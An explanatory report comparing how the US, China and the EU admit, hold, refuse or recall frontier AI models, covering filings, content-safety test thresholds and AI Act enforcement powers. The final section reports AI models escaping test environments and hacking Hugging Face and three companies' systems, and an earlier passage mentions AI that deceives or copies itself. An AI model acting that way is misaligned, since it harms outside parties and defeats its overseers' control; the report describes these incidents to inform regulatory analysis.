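# State Power to Admit, Hold or Refuse Frontier AI Models

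## What it means to admit, hold or refuse an AI model

Private companies build the most capable AI models, and governments have begun to take part in deciding who may use them. A government can let a model reach users, delay or narrow its release, bar it, or pull it back. The United States did two of these things in June 2026. On June 12 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers after a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each customer, about 20 at launch.

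No statute provided for licensing AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The government may still have been exercising a power over release, depending on what counts as one.

### Models, stages and decisions

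A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, gives almost this definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and notes that the benchmark changes over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) also defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed amount of computing. Lawmakers often want a definition that is easier to check. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies any broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, as a frontier model, even if it has fallen far behind the most capable models.

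Deployment means making a model available for use. It can widen in four stages: use inside the developer, access for selected partners, public access through a hosted service, and release of the model's weights for download. Weights are the trained parameters that make up the model. A model may skip a stage or stop at one. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

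When partners or hosted users access a model, the developer keeps control of it and can close their accounts. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. Other firms build hosted models into decision chains, where the model's output is one of the steps leading to an action such as a loan, a diagnosis or a software change. Switching off a model used this way interrupts other people's work too.

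A state can intervene before each stage. Admitting a model means letting it proceed to that stage, with or without conditions. Holding it means delaying or narrowing deployment while a question is open. Refusing it means barring it from the stage until the model or its safeguards change. Withdrawing a deployed model means ending or restricting its availability, which amounts to refusal during deployment. A pre-deployment threshold is a test or condition that a model must meet before moving to a wider stage, such as a limit on how much help it gives with cyberattacks.

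Each decision concerns a stage, so one model can be subject to two decisions at once. In late June 2026, the US government was admitting GPT-5.6 to partners while holding it back from the public. The EU's AI Act uses some of the same words differently. It uses "withdrawal" for preventing an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available, and "recall" for disabling or taking back a system that deployers already have.

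### Duties that leave the decision with the developer

The OECD's principles on licensing and permitting describe licences and permits as formal authorisations that governments may require before an activity can begin. Much of the law on frontier AI requires no such authorisation.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but this notification duty gives the office no power to block the model. Under a separate disclosure duty, developers must publish a transparency report on a new model before or when they deploy it, so users may get the model before anyone outside the company has read the report. State legislators have mostly settled for duties of this kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how newer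 bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York dropped the shutdown requirement found in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

Voluntary testing gives officials more information. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from five companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI, before public release. Under a purely voluntary agreement, the developer may release the model whatever the testers find. Liability applies later still, by holding people responsible for harm. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but such a prosecution leaves the model on sale. The prospect of liability may well make a developer delay a release, but the decision remains with the developer. Finally, a legislature can forbid particular uses. The opening article of the EU's AI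 Act, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, refers to "prohibitions of certain AI practices", which include social scoring. A company that uses a general-purpose model to score citizens breaks that rule, but everyone else can keep using the model.

Under any of these arrangements, a developer that has met its duties can release its model even if an official objects. If a law does not allow this, the official has a power over release, whatever the law calls that power.

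### Six parts of a power over release

Two such powers can look alike and work very differently, so it helps to describe each by the same six parts.

The trigger is the property that brings a model under review. A developer can work out whether its model will pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it has to ask the government whether the model meets the trigger in Executive Order 14409, which is based on a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Evidence is what the authority examines, such as the developer's own test results or the model itself. Under the order, the government could get access to the model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. The decider is the official or body that makes the decision, such as the Director of the National Security Agency, who determines which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order.

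The default on silence determines whether the developer may release a model if the authority does not decide in time. The remedy is what the authority can do about a model that fails or a developer that ignores the process, such as imposing conditions, levying a fine or ordering a shutdown. Review is a way to contest or reopen the decision, before a court, a higher official or the same office later. A strong remedy without review comes close to arbitrary power, the power to interfere without having to follow known rules, give reasons or answer to anyone.

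Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma (2020), in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, explain that a legal system can treat an authority's silence on an application as a tacit rejection, which the applicant may then challenge, or as approval, and that no system relies on one of these alone. According to the Polish government's *Silent Approval Procedure*, Poland now deems some business applications approved if the authority neither decides nor objects by the deadline. *Tacit consent*, guidance from Knowsley Council in England, has the same rule but exempts applications that could affect public safety or health.

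Suppose a company submits a fictional model, Heron, for review in two countries before public release. Both countries have the same trigger, evidence, decider, remedy and review, and both allow 30 days for a decision. If the office hasn't decided by then, the company may release Heron in Permitland but not in Barland. In each country, ten companies apply on the same day, and the office reviews the applications one at a time, with Heron seventh.

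If each office has enough staff for ten reviews a month, both finish reviewing Heron on day 21. Both find any dangerous fault, and they refuse Heron if it has one and admit it otherwise. If each office has staff for only four reviews a month, both finish around day 53, more than three weeks late.

| Heron's condition | Enough staff, either country | Too few staff, Permitland | Too few staff, Barland |
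| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous fault | Refused on day 21 | Released on day 31 | Barred on day 31 |
| No fault | Admitted on day 21 | Released on day 31 | Barred on day 31 |

The staff cut reverses the outcome for the dangerous model in Permitland and for the harmless one in Barland, although the safety standard has not changed and nobody has examined Heron. If ten applications keep arriving every month, six models a month go to market unexamined in Permitland. In Barland, if the office keeps late applications in the queue, 72 are waiting after a year, and a new applicant faces a delay of about 18 months.

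The default also changes how officials behave. An official in Barland can stop a model by never opening its file, without giving a written reason. An official in Permitland who has doubts on day 29 must either admit the model or refuse it on thin evidence. Knowsley's exceptions reflect a common judgement that something dangerous should not be released just because officials failed to respond. That is a reason to prefer Barland's rule for models that could do irreversible harm, though the rule's drawbacks depend on the size of the office. If officials can only withdraw models, the default is the same as Permitland's but without a deadline, so a model stays available until somebody acts.

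### Formal and practical power

Formal power is what the law entitles an authority to order, and practical power is what the authority can bring about. Permitland's office has ample formal power but little practical power once it loses its staff. An authority can also have more practical power than formal power.

OpenAI's limited preview is the obvious candidate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That seems right as a description of formal power, since the executive order stops short of formal licensing or required preclearance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch and changed course because the government asked. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before.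 *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, notes that the government is also a significant customer for many AI developers. The Center for American Progress concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, likewise calls it de facto involuntary preapproval.

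Compliance alone does not prove that a company was afraid to decline. OpenAI gave its own safety reason for a phased release, which was that tests cannot capture every way people might use the model. But it also called the government's process a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That explanation makes most sense if OpenAI expected that declining would delay the public launch. The preview was therefore quite probably a hold in practice, although the government had no formal power to impose one. It was not a refusal, because both sides expected a wider release to follow.

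In Anthropic's case, a legal order covered only foreign nationals, but the company cut off everyone in order to comply. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats the export rules as poorly suited to the purpose. Anthropic objected to the process but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statute.

A law might require a developer only to file documents about its model, but let officials leave the filing unaccepted. This is notification if the developer may go ahead once it has sent the documents, but permission if it must wait for an acceptance, a filing number or a place on a register. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the ground rules for federal agencies, already includes "registration" in its definition of a licence, along with any "other form of permission". Critics such as the James Madison Institute, a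 US advocacy think tank, argue that China turned a registration process into a licensing regime.

If a state has neither accepted nor rejected a filing and has no deadline for doing so, the filing is formally on hold. For the developer, this may be indistinguishable from refusal, and in one respect worse, because there may be no decision to appeal. A rule that treats silence as rejection after a fixed time would at least create one.

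The definitions are hardest to apply when a company uses a model only internally. Such a model is deployed, at the internal stage, and may be doing consequential work. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe companies using versions with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems, including to help design the next model. But California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It asks large developers for periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, but lets them decide whether to use the model. These disclosures lack detail, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that they cover a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

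The European Union has not settled whether its AI Act covers AI that a developer uses only internally. Pistillo argues that the Act reaches internal systems because "putting into service" includes supply for a provider's own use in the Union, unless the provider built and uses the system solely for scientific research and development. For models, the Act's Recital 97, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, exempts some purely internal uses, but models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant obligations. The recital also excludes models used before market release solely for research, development and prototyping. That exclusion may or may not cover a model that writes its successor's code. A regulator would have to settle this to establish its formal power, and would first have to know that the model exists. The June 2026 directive avoided the question because it depended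 on the user's nationality, and it barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from both models.

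## China: a filing that works as a permission

In China, a duty to file AI products became a need for permission while the text of the law stayed almost the same.

The duty to file began with recommendation algorithms, the software that picks which videos or news items a user sees. Under Article 24 of rules that took effect in March 2022, providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people had to file basic facts and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. Because the filing could come after launch, the office receiving it was not deciding whether to admit the service. Bit Wise argues in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk that draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, that this timing points to a simple registration.

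Regulators repeated the duty in late 2022 for "deep synthesis", which largely overlaps with generative AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, on paper applied the same duty to a new product. Article 17 requires providers whose services could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules.

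In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, added a second filing to the first. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement: providers file their algorithms with the central CAC and their generative services with the provincial CAC. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the algorithm filing is largely a formality. The filing for large models is much harder because the authorities test the model themselves before the public can use it. The CAC does not use the name "large model filing". One lawyer explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

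### How a developer files a large model

The developer first tests its model and writes a security self-assessment. It attaches its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing.

A national standard in force since November 1, 2025 sets out how this testing should work. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists all 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to subvert state power, pornography, and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information.

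The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so to pass, a model must give acceptable answers to some political questions rather than refuse them all.

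The developer must also drop any source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". The other pass marks are these:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
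| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% mark is an average across risks, so a model can reach it while failing completely on one of them. If 50 of 2,000 questions are about inciting separatism, a model that gets all 50 wrong loses only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test offers some protection, but it only has to cover politics and discrimination.

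The standard is recommended, so it does not bind developers by itself. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which file models of their own. Provincial offices often ask for higher scores than those in the standard, according to NetEase, a technology company that sells help with compliance. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, reports that NetEase advised preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase gave this advice when the standard was still a draft, but the final version kept the minimums of 2,000 questions and a 95% refusal rate.

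The developer supplies all of this evidence and could easily fake some of it, for example by training on forbidden data and leaving it out of the paperwork. The official tests are harder to get around. The developer opens test accounts for the provincial office, and officials, or possibly outside agencies working for them, question the model directly. The CAC has not published the questions. If the testers dislike the answers, the developer retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Bit Wise reports conflicting accounts of whether provincial offices run these tests themselves or only forward documents to Beijing, and the practice may differ by province.

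Once the central CAC accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list. Applications that call an already filed model can instead register with the local office, which is easier. Once online, they must display the model's name and filing number, or their own registration number.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration by October 31, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024) puts the number of filed services at 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts it at 748 a year later. Providers therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared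 with 446 in all of 2025.

### Registration or licence?

Bit Wise notes that two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, drawing on lawyers' observations, writes that many developers only have to register their security assessments with a local CAC office and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat the process as "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied a model was safe.

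The CAC publishes only successful filings, so its figures don't show how many developers have tried and not passed. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to "fail". A developer whose model does not pass changes it and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which only about 45% had registered, leaving around 170 without a filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned a public launch, and no public data shows how many of the other unregistered models were stuck in the filing process.

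In early 2025, Apple and its partner Alibaba submitted several products to the CAC as part of Apple's attempt to bring its AI features to Chinese iPhones. By June the applications had stalled amid trade tensions with the United States, according to a Financial Times report relayed in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). At the end of March 2026, a software glitch switched the features on for some users in mainland China. Apple quickly withdrew them and said the rollout would depend on regulatory approval, as City News Service reported.

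Apple's service appeared on the CAC's list on July 15, 2026. The official notice, reproduced in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (张, 2026), lists it as one of seven phone-based services with new filing information. *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the listing as regulatory clearance, required for any company offering generative AI to the Chinese public. Both descriptions are accurate, because what Apple completed was legally a filing but worked in practice as a permission, which it had waited more than a year to receive.

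The CAC may not be responsible for the whole delay. Tate (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* that Apple still had not launched the features in mainland China in mid-October, although the clearance in that headline suggests that some approvals were still missing in July. The reasons for the wait are unclear. Apple World Today relays a report that regulators had warned foreign companies of a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with a local partner. If that is right, the length of the wait depends partly on whether a company has a local partner, which is not among the 31 risks.

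Sheehan's reading is better for large models offered to the public. Officials get access before launch, they can keep a model offline, and a developer that hears nothing has to wait, as in Barland. Zhang's reading fits the older algorithm filing and the local registration of applications. It also gets some support from how many services the CAC admits, and how quickly, although fast approval is still a form of permission. In February 2026 Beijing's authorities put the average filing time at two months, after they began offering companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If that average covers only completed filings, it leaves out applicants still going through the process.

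### What the filing screens for and what it misses

The insiders who spoke to Bit Wise all expected the official tests to focus on content. The standard also suggests this focus. It requires developers to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly, but the library only has to cover politics and discrimination. Other parts of the standard protect users' privacy and limit how long minors can use a service. Still, controlling speech is a large part of this safety review's purpose, whereas elsewhere the concern is that a safety review might expand to include it.

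Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. The standard's predecessor, a technical document from February 2024, included a clause telling providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons (AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). It gave no test for any of these. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the clause, as Bit Wise notes, and the 31 risks listed in the final version do not explicitly include these dangers. An official could perhaps fit some of them under "endangering national security" or the promotion of terrorism.

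The tests are also limited because they grade answers to prepared questions. Bit Wise points out that the draft did not require red teaming, which means deliberately trying to talk a model out of its safeguards. The final version still uses question banks to measure safe answers and refusals. A model that could break into a computer network with the right tools might score full marks, because the tests would not give it those tools. Officials may test for such abilities privately, but no public document shows that they do.

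The filing requirement has little to do with capability either. A weak chatbot needs a filing if it is open to the public and could influence opinion, while a frontier model that a company uses only internally does not. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have covered more, but after public comments the regulators limited the final text to services for the public in mainland China. Much of what models do within decision-making processes therefore needs no filing. A bank can use an unfiled model to sort loan applications internally, and a developer can use one to write code. The boundary is unclear, though, because officials seem to read "public-facing" fairly broadly and may include some products meant for businesses.

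Use abroad also falls outside the filing requirement, and Bit Wise thought some companies might launch overseas first while they wait for a result at home. It is less clear whether the requirement covers open-weight models. The standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces "etc.", and a developer that only posts its weights for download may not be one. A company that builds a public chatbot on those weights would need to file it, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.

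The changes in 2026 mostly added new kinds of product to the filing system. Rules on AI services that imitate human interaction came into force in July, and one such service completed its filing in September or October. The CAC now also separately counts services that run on the phone. The standard requires these services to fetch new keyword lists and security updates whenever the phone is online, which gives the provider some control over a model that runs outside its own servers.

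Enforcement after launch also grew. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. That is more than six times the number of filings and registrations combined. The products may have broken various rules, but review before launch seems to stop only part of what the regulator objects to. The system still rests on interim measures, though the bulletin also reports that the state planning agency wants to speed up work on an AI law.

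### A second power, over exports

On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules, but could not export prohibited ones. The prohibited group would include the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

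This power differs from the CAC's filing in who decides and what triggers it. The ministries would consider what a technology contains and whom it serves, not its effect on Chinese public opinion, so a model could pass every content test in China and still be barred from export.

The draft export rules distinguish between handing over technology and letting foreigners use it. They cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. By contrast, the American directive against Anthropic in June barred foreigners from using models that stayed on the company's own servers. A Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers from servers at home would probably fall outside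 both the CAC's filing requirement and the draft export rules.

China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that officials present the draft as a way to protect national security and core technologies while keeping the country open. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne links it to China's competition with Washington. These accounts are compatible, since a routine update can still include entries chosen with a rival in mind.

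The catalogue is still a draft, but part of the scheme already applies. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Formally, this too is only a registration, and it is too early to tell whether the ministries will accept every entry or hold some back, as the CAC does with large models.

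## European Union: the power to restrict and recall a model on the market

A developer can put a general-purpose model on the European Union's market without getting a permit or waiting for anyone to accept a filing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene once the model is on the market. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, request the model's restriction or recall, and fine the developer. The developer's duties begin before the model reaches the market, often while it is still in training.

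### Systemic risk and the duties that come with it

The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the AI Act's definition, which has three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer to the companies that build on its model and then to their customers.

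If hundreds of companies use the same frontier model to write software, and it leaves the same security hole in all of it, that risk plausibly meets all three parts. A model that treats some loan applicants unfairly would spread harm just as widely if hundreds of lenders used it, but the risk may fail the first part because much weaker models have the same fault.

Under Article 51, the European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer does not need an answer or permission from the Commission.

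All developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

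The Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025, turns these duties into steps. Before release, a signatory writes a safety framework that states how much risk it will accept. It tests the model for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The full report can arrive up to 15 working days late if the signatory sends an interim version and the office believes the signatory is acting in good faith.

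The Code therefore contains a pre-deployment threshold, but the developer sets it and decides whether the model has passed. In July 2026, Henna Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models must be evaluated "before the models are placed on the EU market". They must be, but the developer does the evaluation, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the result.

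*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the voluntary Code, while Meta had not by May 2026. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other developers should expect more requests for information.

### Four powers

Four articles of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online with short summaries, contain the powers that took effect in August.

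| Power | When the Commission can use it | The developer's protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs documents or facts to check compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | The request for access must give reasons, and the developer can object that an outside expert is not independent |
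| Request measures, up to recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Reasons and a hearing, which can come afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules or failed to comply with one of the requests above, deliberately or through negligence | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to answer, and full review by the EU's Court of Justice |

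Article 91 lets the Commission ask for the documents that the developer must already keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets officials or outside experts examine the model itself. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before such an evaluation. An evaluation may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office.

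The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an evaluation to include access to the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the business association AI & Partners objected to the March draft because employee-level access was an inconsistent standard and developers had no way to contest the terms before complying. The final version keeps employee-level access and requires it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but adds no way to contest the terms beforehand. It gives developers 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft.

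Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, but the developer has no right to one. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding against them. A developer could commit in this way to postponing a wider release, which would amount to a hold it had proposed itself.

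The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum therefore applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for every kind of failure, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for withholding information or access.

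A developer that ignores a recall request faces the same maximum fine. A company that earns far more than 3% of its turnover in Europe might find it cheaper to pay the fine and keep selling, at least until the Commission found a second infringement. The effect of the Commission's formal power to recall a model therefore depends partly on how much a fine would deter the developer.

The developer's rights also vary with the measure. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer facing a recall has the procedural rights in Article 94, which borrows from the EU's general law on product checks. It is entitled to a statement of the grounds and, unless the matter is too urgent, at least ten working days to be heard. It can also ask the EU courts to annul the recall. The judges would review the recall's legality but would not choose a different measure, and the developer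 would normally have to comply in the meantime unless they suspended the recall.

### A recall without a finding of serious risk

*Article 93* lists three kinds of measure. Point (a) covers steps to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54. Point (b) covers measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Point (c) covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and has no such condition. Its only explicit limit is the phrase "where necessary and appropriate", which applies to all three points.

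Read literally, point (c) lets the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model, so the harshest measure needs less proof than a milder one. The Commission could even request a recall of a model without systemic risk, perhaps because the developer persistently refused to publish a summary of its training data. Commentators describe the power more narrowly. Wilson Sonsini writes that the office may use it "in serious cases", and Christoph links it to noncompliance or serious systemic risk. These are reasonable predictions of what the Commission will do, but point (c) contains neither condition.

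A court might well add a condition. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why a correction or a partial restriction would not be enough. The condition in point (b) would also have little effect if officials could avoid it by requesting a harsher measure. But requiring an evaluation before every recall would help a developer that refused to let evaluators in. No court has ruled on this yet. The most plausible reading is that the Commission can recall a model without finding a serious systemic risk, but only if the developer's breach is grave and milder measures would fail.

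### Stopping a model before release

The Act's scope suggests that the Commission has to wait until a model is on the market to act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act covers developers "placing on the market" general-purpose models and excludes research, testing and development before that point. But the duty to notify fits poorly with this reading, since it can arise months before release.

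The implementing regulation gives the Commission a clearer basis for acting early. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures without first opening formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

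Suppose the developer of a fictional model, Heron, trains it past the threshold, doesn't notify the Commission and announces a European launch for the following week. The failure to notify would already be an infringement, so if Heron posed an urgent danger, the Commission could order the developer to delay the launch. If the developer had notified the Commission on time, officials would need evidence of some other breach, such as a careless risk assessment, and they might not have seen enough of the model to find one.

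An order of this kind would be a hold, and the developer could challenge its legal basis. The Commission adopted the regulation under two clauses of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that neither clause covers a ban on release, and that the Act's section on supervising these models does not mention interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the regulation only provides a faster procedure. The developer's argument seems stronger for a first release than for a model already on sale, because a measure against a first release also conflicts with the exclusion for research and testing.

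### Staff and dialogue

The Commission prefers to begin with technical dialogues with developers, which it calls "a first tool of choice" in its answer to a question about *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough, and it expected the dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify after August.

This preference also suits a small office. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Christoph considers the office seriously short of resources and cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also plans to expand its capacity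 to evaluate models, but Virkkunen expects this to be operational only by 2027. A staff shortage in the EU leaves models on the market unexamined, rather than delaying their release as it does in China.

In May 2026, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and dialogue was the only tool they had. They also wanted Anthropic to make the model available in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The new powers would help the Commission get answers about the model but not bring it to the EU, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe but cannot require a company to sell it there.

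The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes how the Commission sent requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to developers it did not name. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

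The first serious test of these powers concerns models that escaped their developers' test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission before telling the public.

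The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. On October 9 the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

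On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A little over four months after the disclosures, the Commission had therefore gone no further than requesting information under Article 91. Formal proceedings would concern a possible fine and would not themselves restrict a model, although the Commission could request a restriction separately.

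Early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggest that a fine could take a long time. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the law's main duties took effect, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

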